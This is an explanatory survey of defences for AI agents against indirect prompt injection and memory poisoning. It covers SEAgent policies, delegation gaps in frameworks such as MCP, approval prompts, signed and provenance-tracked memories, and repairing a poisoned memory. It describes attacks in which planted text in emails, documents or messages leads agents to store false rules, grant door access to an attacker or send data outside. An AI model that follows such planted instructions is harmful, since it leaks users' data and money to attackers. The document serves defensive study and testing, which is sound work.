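Before the agents run, someone labels every tool, agent and database. A tool's labels record whether it acts on local data, outside services or physical objects, and whether it reads, writes or executes. They also record how sensitive the tool is and whether its output is private or comes from an unverified source. As the agents work, SEAgent graphs how information moves between them. Before each tool call, it checks the graph against a set of policies. Each policy describes a route through the graph and specifies whether to block the call, allow it or ask the user. SEAgent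 tries the most specific policies first and allows the call if none applies.

In the door-lock case, the graph runs from the search agent to the lock agent to the unlocking tool. One policy blocks all but the least sensitive tools if an unverified agent appears anywhere on the route. SEAgent therefore blocks the request to unlock the door, even though the lock agent is allowed to unlock it. Another policy blocks sensitive actions that follow from unverified outside information, which covers cases where an honest agent has read hostile content.

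The next table gives the main results. AgentDojo tests resistance to indirect prompt injection, and API-Bank tests whether an agent makes the right tool calls in ordinary conversations.

| Test | Measure | Unprotected agent | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Successful attacks | 39.14% | 0% |
| API-Bank, all tasks | Correct calls | 72.97% | 68.29% |
| API-Bank, two-tool tasks | Correct calls | 74.39% | 50.00% |
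| API-Bank, one-tool tasks | Time per task | 1.83 seconds | 5.79 seconds |
| API-Bank, one-tool tasks | Tokens per task | 3,559 | 4,811 |

SEAgent also stopped every attack in InjecAgent, another injection benchmark. These results depend on correct labels, which a language model assigned and people then checked. There is much less evidence for the defence against confused deputies, which Ji and colleagues tested only on the door-lock case.

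The average loss of correct calls is modest, but the loss on two-tool tasks is substantial. Ji and colleagues attribute most of the extra time and tokens to the component that carries information between rounds of a conversation, which adds a fixed overhead to short tasks. When they turned off that component and rewrote each conversation as a single request, SEAgent did slightly better than the unprotected agent on one-tool tasks and on tasks with three or more tools, but worse on two-tool tasks.

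The rewritten tests produced only two false alarms. In both, the agent had read Wikipedia before trying to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the false alarms but also let anyone who edits an article influence those actions. This trade-off is inherent in the method because the policy can't distinguish a useful fact from a planted instruction when both come from the same source.

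SEAgent was also tested on travel and mortgage tasks with teams of nine and five agents. It completed more of the tasks than an unprotected system and used about a third fewer tokens, but its policies were switched off because the tools were simulated. These runs therefore don't show how often the policies would interrupt legitimate cooperation between agents.

### What current frameworks leave out

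*Delegation Without Trust* compares the built-in protections of four products with eight requirements for safe delegation. It assumes an attacker fully controls the model's output and examines whether the agent could still exceed the authority it received.

| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Trace authority to a human grant | Absent | Partial |
| Narrow authority at each handover | Absent | Absent |
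| Tie credentials to their holder | Absent | Partial |
| Use short-lived credentials | Absent | Provided |
| Rotate keys automatically | Absent | Disputed |
| Pass on revocations promptly | Absent | Disputed |
| Keep a tamper-evident record | Absent | Disputed |
| Decide outside the model | Absent | Partial |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) restricts each token to a particular server, but it doesn't reduce an agent's authority when that agent delegates to another. "Disputed" marks three places where the paper's tables contradict each other about MCP, with one listing partial coverage and the other listing none.

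The table describes default settings, and developers can add the missing protections. Only the LangGraph result comes from running the software, with a script in place of a live model. The results for CrewAI and AutoGen are based on their code, and those for MCP on its specification. The paper's two authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product in this area. Still, Mellafe Zuvic separately found that LangGraph doesn't check individual calls by default, and Surapani and colleagues agree that MCP doesn't narrow permissions between agents. They found the same gap in Amazon Bedrock Agents, where a second agent runs with the permissions of a general role instead of a subset of the permissions the user delegated.

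Products may also fall short of the standards they claim to follow. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools without authentication. The researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

The paper also describes a broker, a program that every tool call must pass through, built to show that the gap can be closed. The broker issues a narrower token at each handover and ties it to the receiving agent. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with 8,100 when it inherited a token for the whole environment. This difference follows almost directly from the design, since the broker's token covers only the sub-task. The more useful results are that the broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens and took about 2.6 microseconds per decision, so checking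 authority need not slow an agent down noticeably.

As the authors expected, the broker failed when the attacker could impersonate the agent that a stolen token belonged to. They have not yet tested it inside the four products or with a live model. Work across companies would be harder still. Surapani and colleagues sketch a case in which one company's agent calls another's, and conclude that it would meet none of their seven requirements because the companies share no identity provider, policy language or log.

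### Asking a person

A company can also require a person to approve sensitive actions. This works best when the danger is obvious from the request. A clerk who asked for a summary will probably refuse a payment to a stranger, and an administrator who opened a support ticket will probably refuse to create a new administrator. Approval can catch mistakes that nobody wrote a rule for before they do damage. However, the right person has to receive the approval request, and in the BodySnatcher attack the attacker answered it himself.

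Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt that only asks whether to allow an action turns the user into another confused deputy, who lends authority without seeing what the action will do. They want the prompt to show the exact action, its recipient, the data involved and the sources that influenced the request, and to let the user approve the action once, change its details or refuse it.

Frequent approval prompts weaken this protection. Suppose an employee gets 40 requests a day, and one of the 800 in a working month is hostile. Approving without reading would be the right choice 799 times out of 800. Surapani and colleagues warn that people in this position approve mechanically or tell the software to remember their choice. They argue this from general principles, not measurements, and consider the right number of prompts an open question.

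When a policy in SEAgent requires asking the user, the system blocks the action by default, but the user can allow it once or always allow that pattern. Choosing "always allow" creates a permanent exception that takes priority over the original policy. An employee who chooses it to get rid of an annoying prompt also lets any later attacker use the same pattern.

To keep approval prompts rare, Surapani and colleagues would reserve them for payments, deletions, external messages, permission changes and new software releases. Low-risk reading would need only a narrowly scoped token and a log, and software would check actions of intermediate risk. This seems sensible, but an agent that answers customers' emails would still trigger a prompt for every reply.

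### When everyone has permission

None of these measures reliably stops an action that the user, the agents and the task all permit. Ji and colleagues demonstrated such an action against CaMeL, a defence that uses the user's request to fix the order of tool calls before the agent reads any outside text. A homeowner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker's text in that message supplied a different ID. The agent followed the planned order, reading the message and then granting access, but it gave the access to the attacker.

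The intersection would have allowed this because the owner had the right to grant access, the agent had the tool, and the task required the call. A list of approved IDs would have helped only if the daughter's ID was already on it, in which case the owner wouldn't have needed the message. A rule against using outside messages to control the door would have blocked both the attack and the honest request. An approval prompt might have worked, but only if the owner knew his daughter's ID or checked it with her.

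Payments have the same weakness. If the clerk asks the agents to pay this month's invoices, sending money becomes part of the task. A list of verified accounts can stop a payment to a stranger, and a ceiling can limit the size of each payment. But a dishonest supplier whose account is on the list could still overcharge, as long as each payment stays under the ceiling.

Actions that are each permitted can also do harm in combination. A policy can block a known sequence, such as reading private data and then sending an email, and SEAgent has a rule of this kind. Limiting what an agent infers from several harmless sources is harder. Someone's calendar, location and contacts might together reveal a medical condition or a job interview. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no mechanism that limits how much information an agent may combine for a given task.

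## Protecting, checking and cleaning an assistant's memory

A permission check can stop a poisoned assistant only when it tries to use a tool. Defences on the memory can act earlier, but each one misses some attacks or makes the assistant less useful. So the owner also needs a way to remove a planted memory without losing everything else the assistant has learned.

### Controlling what gets saved

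The simplest rule is to save nothing that an outsider could have written. Piet and colleagues tested two versions of this rule on a simulated email assistant, using attack emails tuned to each defence. The first gave the memory software only the user's messages, leaving out the assistant's replies and tool results. In the second, the host marked a session as untrusted once the assistant read or searched the inbox, then blocked all saving for the rest of that session.

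With Gemini 3.1 Pro and a searchable store of past conversations, each version cut attack success from 85% to 5%, or one test in 20. The same assistant leaked data in 5% of tests when it had no memory, so the remaining success may have been unrelated to memory.

Saving only the user's messages doesn't work when the model edits its own list of memories, because the model chooses the words. Piet and colleagues told the model to save only what the user had said, but it didn't do so reliably, even after repeated instructions. The rule also wouldn't stop the promotional links that Microsoft found, since those put a company's words into the user's message.

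Alternatively, the host can ask the user to confirm each new memory. The request should show the exact entry and its source, and the entry should stay out of memory until the user answers. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that some memory managers, such as Mem0, work separately from the conversation. The user may therefore have left before there is anything to confirm. The software could hold entries until the user returns, but people tend to approve a long queue without reading it.

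### Warning the model and scanning documents

A written warning is easier to add because it doesn't require changing the memory software. Huang and colleagues placed a reminder before and after the user's request, telling the agent not to save rules from outside sources without the user's confirmation and to ask before following a stored rule to disclose information.

In their calendar tests on Claude Code, the reminder reduced how often the agent saved the planted rule from 66% of trials to 2% when the rule was in an image, and from 83% to 7% when it was in a PDF, but only from 97% to 84% when it was in plain text. As on OpenClaw, the reminder had little effect once the rule was in memory, and 97% of later attacks still succeeded. The planted text was phrased like a request from the user, so the agent may have treated it as the user's confirmation.

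Pulipaka and colleagues compared four warnings on six models. The first was a plain instruction not to save memories that outside content asks for. The second was that instruction after a program had repeatedly rewritten it to resist attacks. The third put markers around outside text and told the model to save nothing from it, and the fourth combined these markers with the plain instruction. They tested each warning against their original attack and against one tuned to the warning. The table gives the percentage of false memories about preferences and behaviour that each model still saved under whichever attack worked better.

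| Model | Plain instruction | Rewritten instruction | Marked text | Marked text and plain instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8 | 2.6 | 84.0 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 | 15.2 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98.8 | 64.6 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.6 | 25.2 | 78.8 | 68.2 |

The plain instruction was enough for Gemini but almost useless for four of the other models. The rewritten instruction worked best on GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, but marking the text worked far better on Kimi. The rewritten instruction's weakness on Kimi appeared only when the attacker adapted; against the original attack, it had held every model to 6.2% or less. With either instruction, the models still saved what users directly asked them to remember.

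A separate program can also scan for planted instructions, but it has to check the documents the assistant retrieves. Leong tested two filters on the user's message, and neither could catch an instruction that arrived later in a retrieved document. Two more filters, a classifier built from 60 examples and a small language model, checked the retrieved documents. They also missed the false compliance rule, although three much stronger models recognised it.

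Whoever runs the model can also check its internal activity for signs of an attack. Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that use this activity to tell poisoned documents from clean ones. The best single-layer probes had an AUROC of 0.93–0.99. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random poisoned document above a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. As few as 125 training documents were enough to pass 0.95.

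Even a good probe could raise many false alarms, because most documents are harmless. If one document in 1,000 is poisoned, and a probe catches 95% of poisoned documents but also flags 2% of clean ones, about 95% of its warnings would be false. Probes also don't transfer easily between models. When the researchers applied a probe to another model after a simple alignment of the two models' activity, it did no better than guessing, and a more careful alignment raised the score only to 0.74–0.85.

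### What a checksum can detect

A checksum is a short value that software computes from a memory entry's text. If someone edits the text after the assistant saves it, the checksum no longer matches. But a checksum can't detect a rule that was already false when the assistant saved it through its normal route, because the software computed the checksum from the false text.

An intruder who can edit the entry may also be able to replace an ordinary checksum. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, prevents this with a signature that requires a secret key:

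signature = HMAC(key; text, session, time)

HMAC is a standard way to sign a message with a key so that nobody without the key can produce the right signature. The host ignores any entry whose signature is missing or wrong.

Sharma tested signed memory entries on a company assistant, using false policies about matters such as spending limits. When the attacker wrote directly to the database, 93–100% of attacks succeeded without signatures and none succeeded with them. When the attacker was an ordinary user whose false policy the assistant saved and signed, 93–100% succeeded despite the signatures. These rates come from 15 scenarios per setting, but the difference follows from the design.

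Sharma notes that changing the signing key makes every older entry fail the check. Unlike the credential resets described earlier, this would remove a planted rule, but it would also remove the genuine memories. A company could avoid that loss by reviewing the entries first and signing the good ones with the new key.

For poisoned entries with valid signatures, Sharma adds a vote. The software selects the 20 most relevant entries and answers the question five times, each time using five of those entries at random. A judge model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label wins. If one of the 20 entries is poisoned, each draw has a 25% chance of including it. The chance that it appears in at least three of the five draws is

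10(0.25)³(0.75)² + 5(0.25)⁴(0.75) + (0.25)⁵ ≈ 0.104

Sharma presents this 10.4% as an upper limit on the attacker's success rate and reports a measured rate of 8.0% over 450 trials. The guarantee has a small gap, because with three labels two malicious answers can tie for first place. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the attacker adds entries. With three poisoned entries among 20, the limit rises to 68%, and in a store of only 13 entries, attacks with three poisoned entries succeeded 93% of the time.

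The vote requires five answers and five judgments for every question, and the share of ordinary questions answered correctly fell from 90% to 85%. The vote also depends on a judge that can recognise a malicious answer, and a company with a reliable judge could reject such answers without a vote.

A simpler method did better in the same test, with 3.8% of attacks succeeding. It answered once with memory and once without, and used the answer without memory if the two disagreed. If the trials were independent, a gap this large between the methods would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, though Sharma calls them comparable because their uncertainty ranges just overlap. The simpler method comes with no guarantee, and it would presumably discard true memories about anything the model couldn't know on its own.

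### Recording what each memory came from

A signature on an entry doesn't reveal what the assistant had read when it wrote the entry. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, add this information. For each new memory, their software records which earlier entries the model had in front of it and estimates how much each one influenced the result. The new memory then takes a label from those earlier entries, called its parents:

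label(c) = max { label(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

Here c is the new memory, p is a parent, and w is the estimated influence of p on c, from 0 to 1. Labels run from 0 for a trusted source to 3 for an outside one. The software ignores parents whose influence doesn't exceed the threshold τ and gives the new memory the least trusted of the remaining parents' labels. In the office manager's case, the rule about copying contracts would inherit the label of the supplier's document, and so would any summary based on the rule.

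The weak point is the estimate of influence. Ouyang and Hou describe a chain of rewrites in which the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted label survives four rewrites but is lost at the fifth, and the software then treats the memory as trusted. They say a chain of this length needs a threshold of 0.10 or lower. The safest option is to count everything in the model's context as a full influence, but that also puts the untrusted label on many harmless memories.

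In the main tests of MemLineage, a script played the agent, so every run gave the same result. Signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of attack, and MemLineage stopped all three. With a live model in a deliberately vulnerable setup, attacks succeeded on all six banking tasks without MemLineage and on none with it. In the ordinary setup, only one of the six succeeded without protection. These tests show that the labels work when the estimates of influence are good, but six tasks are too few to measure how often a live system would get those estimates wrong.

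Recording where each memory came from makes other storage rules easier to enforce. For example, an assistant could store claims from outside documents separately from the user's preferences and use those claims only as reference material. Without these records, the model has to decide where each memory belongs, and it may store a supplier's claim as a user preference.

A memory made from other memories should also expire no later than the earliest expiry date among them. The office manager's assistant saved the false rule on 2 March and used it on 23 March, so a 14-day limit would have removed the rule in time. But if the assistant had copied the rule into a summary on 12 March, and the summary had its own 14-day limit, the rule would have stayed in memory until 26 March.

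### Loading memories without obeying them

Developers can put memories in a marked section and tell the model to treat them as data. Role markers have little effect on how models interpret text, so this is weak protection on its own. Leong tested a prompt that told agents to check where recalled facts came from and to refuse stored instructions to send data outside. Every attack still succeeded on the seven open models whose results without the prompt could be reproduced. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' result for memories already in place, though neither experiment tested such a warning on Claude, Gemini or GPT-5 models.

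Labels are more useful when software enforces them. In MemLineage, a separate program reads the labels before a sensitive tool call and checks which sources may supply each important value. A payment's recipient, for example, could come from a trusted bill or the user's new request, but not from a stranger's document. The program can refuse the call, ask the user, retry without the untrusted memory, or replace a suspect value with one from an approved record. The assistant can still use the supplier's document to answer questions about the supplier.

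Leong's most effective defence removed the tool that retrieves the contents of memories, and attack success fell to zero on the same seven models. In separate tests, however, three models from Mistral, Z.AI and OpenAI searched the company's documents again, found the original false rule and followed it in 32.5–97.5% of runs. Leong reports that the defence didn't stop agents from attempting an ordinary email task, but measured this in sessions with no earlier memories, so the result doesn't show what an assistant loses when it can't read its memory.

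Under Piet and colleagues' strictest defence, the assistant can still read its memory, but the host blocks every tool that sends email once a session has read the inbox or loaded a memory saved after the inbox was read. This stopped all attacks on both models and every memory design. They also tried limiting each memory to 80 characters, to separate the attacker's instruction from the condition that triggers it, but some attacks fitted within the limit.

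The next table shows the security of all four defences with Gemini 3.1 Pro and their effect on usefulness. Average usefulness is the mean success rate over seven kinds of ordinary task. The harmonic mean of the same rates drops much more when one kind of task fails badly. For example, if six kinds always succeed and the seventh succeeds 5% of the time, the ordinary average is 86% but the harmonic mean is 27%. A harmonic mean of zero means that at least one kind of task failed every time.

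| Defence | Searchable conversations: average | Harmonic mean | Attacks | Mem0: average | Harmonic mean | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 85% | 94% | 93% | 80% |
| Save only the user's messages | 89% | 70% | 5% | 76% | 50% | 10% |
| Save nothing after reading email | 71% | 0% | 5% | 66% | 0% | 5% |
| Limit entries to 80 characters | 89% | 88% | 30% | 79% | 64% | 20% |
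| Send nothing after untrusted text | 71% | 0% | 0% | 65% | 0% | 0% |

Saving only the user's messages seems the best compromise, but it makes an assistant worse at recalling its own earlier answers. With searchable conversations, Gemini's success rate at this fell from 95% to 25%, so an assistant that had written a study plan might not be able to continue it the following week. The ban on sending also stops an assistant from replying to an email it has read, which is a large part of the job, though an assistant that only reads and files messages would lose very little.

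### Repairing memory without deleting all of it

If a planted memory gets past these defences, the owner has to remove it along with anything the assistant has built on it. Uyar's manuscript *Selective Revocation and Replay* describes how to do this when the software has recorded what each entry was derived from. Someone first marks the suspect source. The software then withdraws every memory derived from it and repeats the affected writes using only clean inputs.

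Suppose the office manager's assistant has six entries in its records, and an investigator marks the supplier's document as suspect.

| Entry | Made from | After marking entry 1 | After replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supplier's document | Outside source | Suspect | Excluded |
| 2. User's request to send contracts as PDFs | User | Kept | Kept |
| 3. Rule about copying contracts to the archive | 1 | Revoked | Gone |
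| 4. Preference for PDFs | 2 | Kept | Kept |
| 5. Summary of how to send contracts | 3 and 4 | Revoked | Rewritten from 4 |
| 6. Checklist for renewing contracts | 5 | Revoked | Rewritten from the new 5 |

Deleting only entry 3 would leave the rule in the summary and the checklist, while deleting everything would lose the preference for PDFs. Revocation and replay removes three entries, rebuilds two of them, and leaves entry 4 unchanged.

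Replay isn't always safe. Suppose the false rule led the assistant to a page on the archive's website, and the checklist came from that page. Removing the rule doesn't show what the assistant would have read instead, so the software can't rebuild the checklist from clean inputs. In such cases Uyar uses a full rollback, which restores a copy of the memory from before the attack and repeats everything that happened afterwards without the hostile input.

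Uyar compared the methods on eight series of tasks, using fixed rules in place of a live model. In the main attack tests, the attack kept working when nobody repaired the memory. On assistants that retrieve separate memories, both full rollback and selective replay stopped it and preserved 75% of the useful information tested. Deleting all memory, or revoking entries without replaying the writes, also stopped the attack but preserved none of that information. After the attack was found, rollback used 17 model calls, selective replay used 9, and doing nothing used 8, so selective replay seems to have added one call and rollback nine.

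For assistants that keep a rolling summary, selective replay always fell back to rollback and saved nothing. Each summary builds on the previous one, which makes it hard to find a clean point to continue from.

A small test with a live model, Qwen2.5 14B, gave similar results for separate memories. The assistant kept following the planted memory in six runs without repair, but in six runs with selective replay it stopped and still remembered the useful facts. In one series of tasks about travel expenses, a planted note sent the assistant to a restricted file. After the software revoked four memories and repeated two writes, the assistant used the public policy again and still remembered the daily meal limit.

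Every test identified the hostile source for the software, usually a single file, so the results don't measure how well it can find one. Uyar also shows that the repaired memory no longer depends on the hostile source if the records are complete, the marked sources include every bad one, and repeating a write with the same inputs gives the same result. The last condition is hard to meet with a live model, which may word a summary differently each time. Repairing the memory also cannot recall an email that the assistant has already sent.

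### The order of a clean-up

The order matters because anything still running, such as a sub-agent, can undo the cleaning. The sequence below is based on dependencies like this one, not on tests of complete incidents.

| Step | Why it belongs here |
|---|---|
| 1. Suspend the agent | It can't act on the planted memory or save more copies during the investigation |
| 2. Preserve and isolate its memory | Investigators keep the evidence, and other agents can't load the poisoned entries |
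| 3. Stop sub-agents and scheduled tasks | They can't restore the false entry or receive new credentials |
| 4. Reset credentials | An intruder loses access before the clean memory goes back |
| 5. Restore verified memory | The agent still has no tools with which to act on anything the owner missed |
| 6. Reconnect tools | The agent regains its powers only after the other steps are complete |

If an intruder is using a stolen credential, the owner should revoke it at once so that the intruder can't keep using it during the first three steps. The owner should wait until step 4 to issue the agent a replacement, even though people usually revoke and replace a credential together.

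In step 2, investigators should copy the memory before deleting anything, because the links between entries show where the false rule spread. When someone removes an entry, MemLineage preserves this evidence by keeping the original record and adding a signed note with the reason. The company should also isolate every shared store that might reinfect the agent, as well as the hostile document, because Leong's agents could rebuild the rule from it.

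Between steps 5 and 6, the owner can test the agent with mock tools. An email tool that records recipients without sending anything would show whether the agent still adds the attacker. The owner has to ask the agent to send a message, because some models in Leong's experiments seemed safe only when the user had asked for a draft.

Vendor guidance covers parts of this sequence. OpenAI's advice on hacked accounts falls mainly under step 4, and its advice on removing a remembered fact falls under step 5. OpenAI treats these as separate problems, so a user who follows only one set of advice will miss part of the clean-up. GitGuardian advises looking for new keys and accounts before shutting out an exposed identity. This comes closer to preserving evidence but could give an intruder access for longer, so the search needs to be quick.

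People who use a hosted assistant usually can't suspend it or inspect its sub-agents. They can get part of the same protection by first disconnecting its apps, then copying the list of memories and removing any scheduled tasks they don't recognise. After that, they can change the password, sign out every device, clean the memory, and finally reconnect the apps.

### Deleting everything or finding the false entry

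Wiping the memory avoids the need to find the false entry, provided that the owner also removes any copies in chats, files and shared stores. This is sensible if the assistant remembers little more than a seat preference, but other users can lose a lot. In Piet and colleagues' tests, Gemini's average success rate on ordinary tasks was 18% with no memory and 74–99% with the four memory designs. An assistant can learn again after a wipe, but a company might have to rebuild months of knowledge about its customers and procedures.

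Reading through the entries may not reveal the false one. Sharma tested a filter that checked for suspicious words, unusual text and entries that seemed out of place. False policies written in ordinary business language passed it every time. He argues that no filter that checks only an entry's content can guarantee protection against an attacker who adapts. Any useful filter has to accept fluent, relevant text, so an attacker can write an otherwise normal entry with one false detail.

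Investigators can check memories more effectively by sorting them by source and possible harm. Suppose an assistant has 300 memories. It saved 40 of them after reading outside text, and six of those 40 affect where it sends data or money. Those six deserve attention first, even if they sound normal. Without a record of where each memory came from, the owner would have to ask the user about every memory that affects where data or money goes.

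When nobody is sure whether an entry is genuine, deleting it is usually safer than keeping it. A user who wants contracts sent as PDFs can say so again in a few seconds, while a false rule about who gets copied on contracts could send the next one to a stranger. Facts that the user can't easily restate need more care. If an entry gives a supplier's bank account, someone should check it with the supplier, using contact details that came from neither the assistant nor the suspect document.
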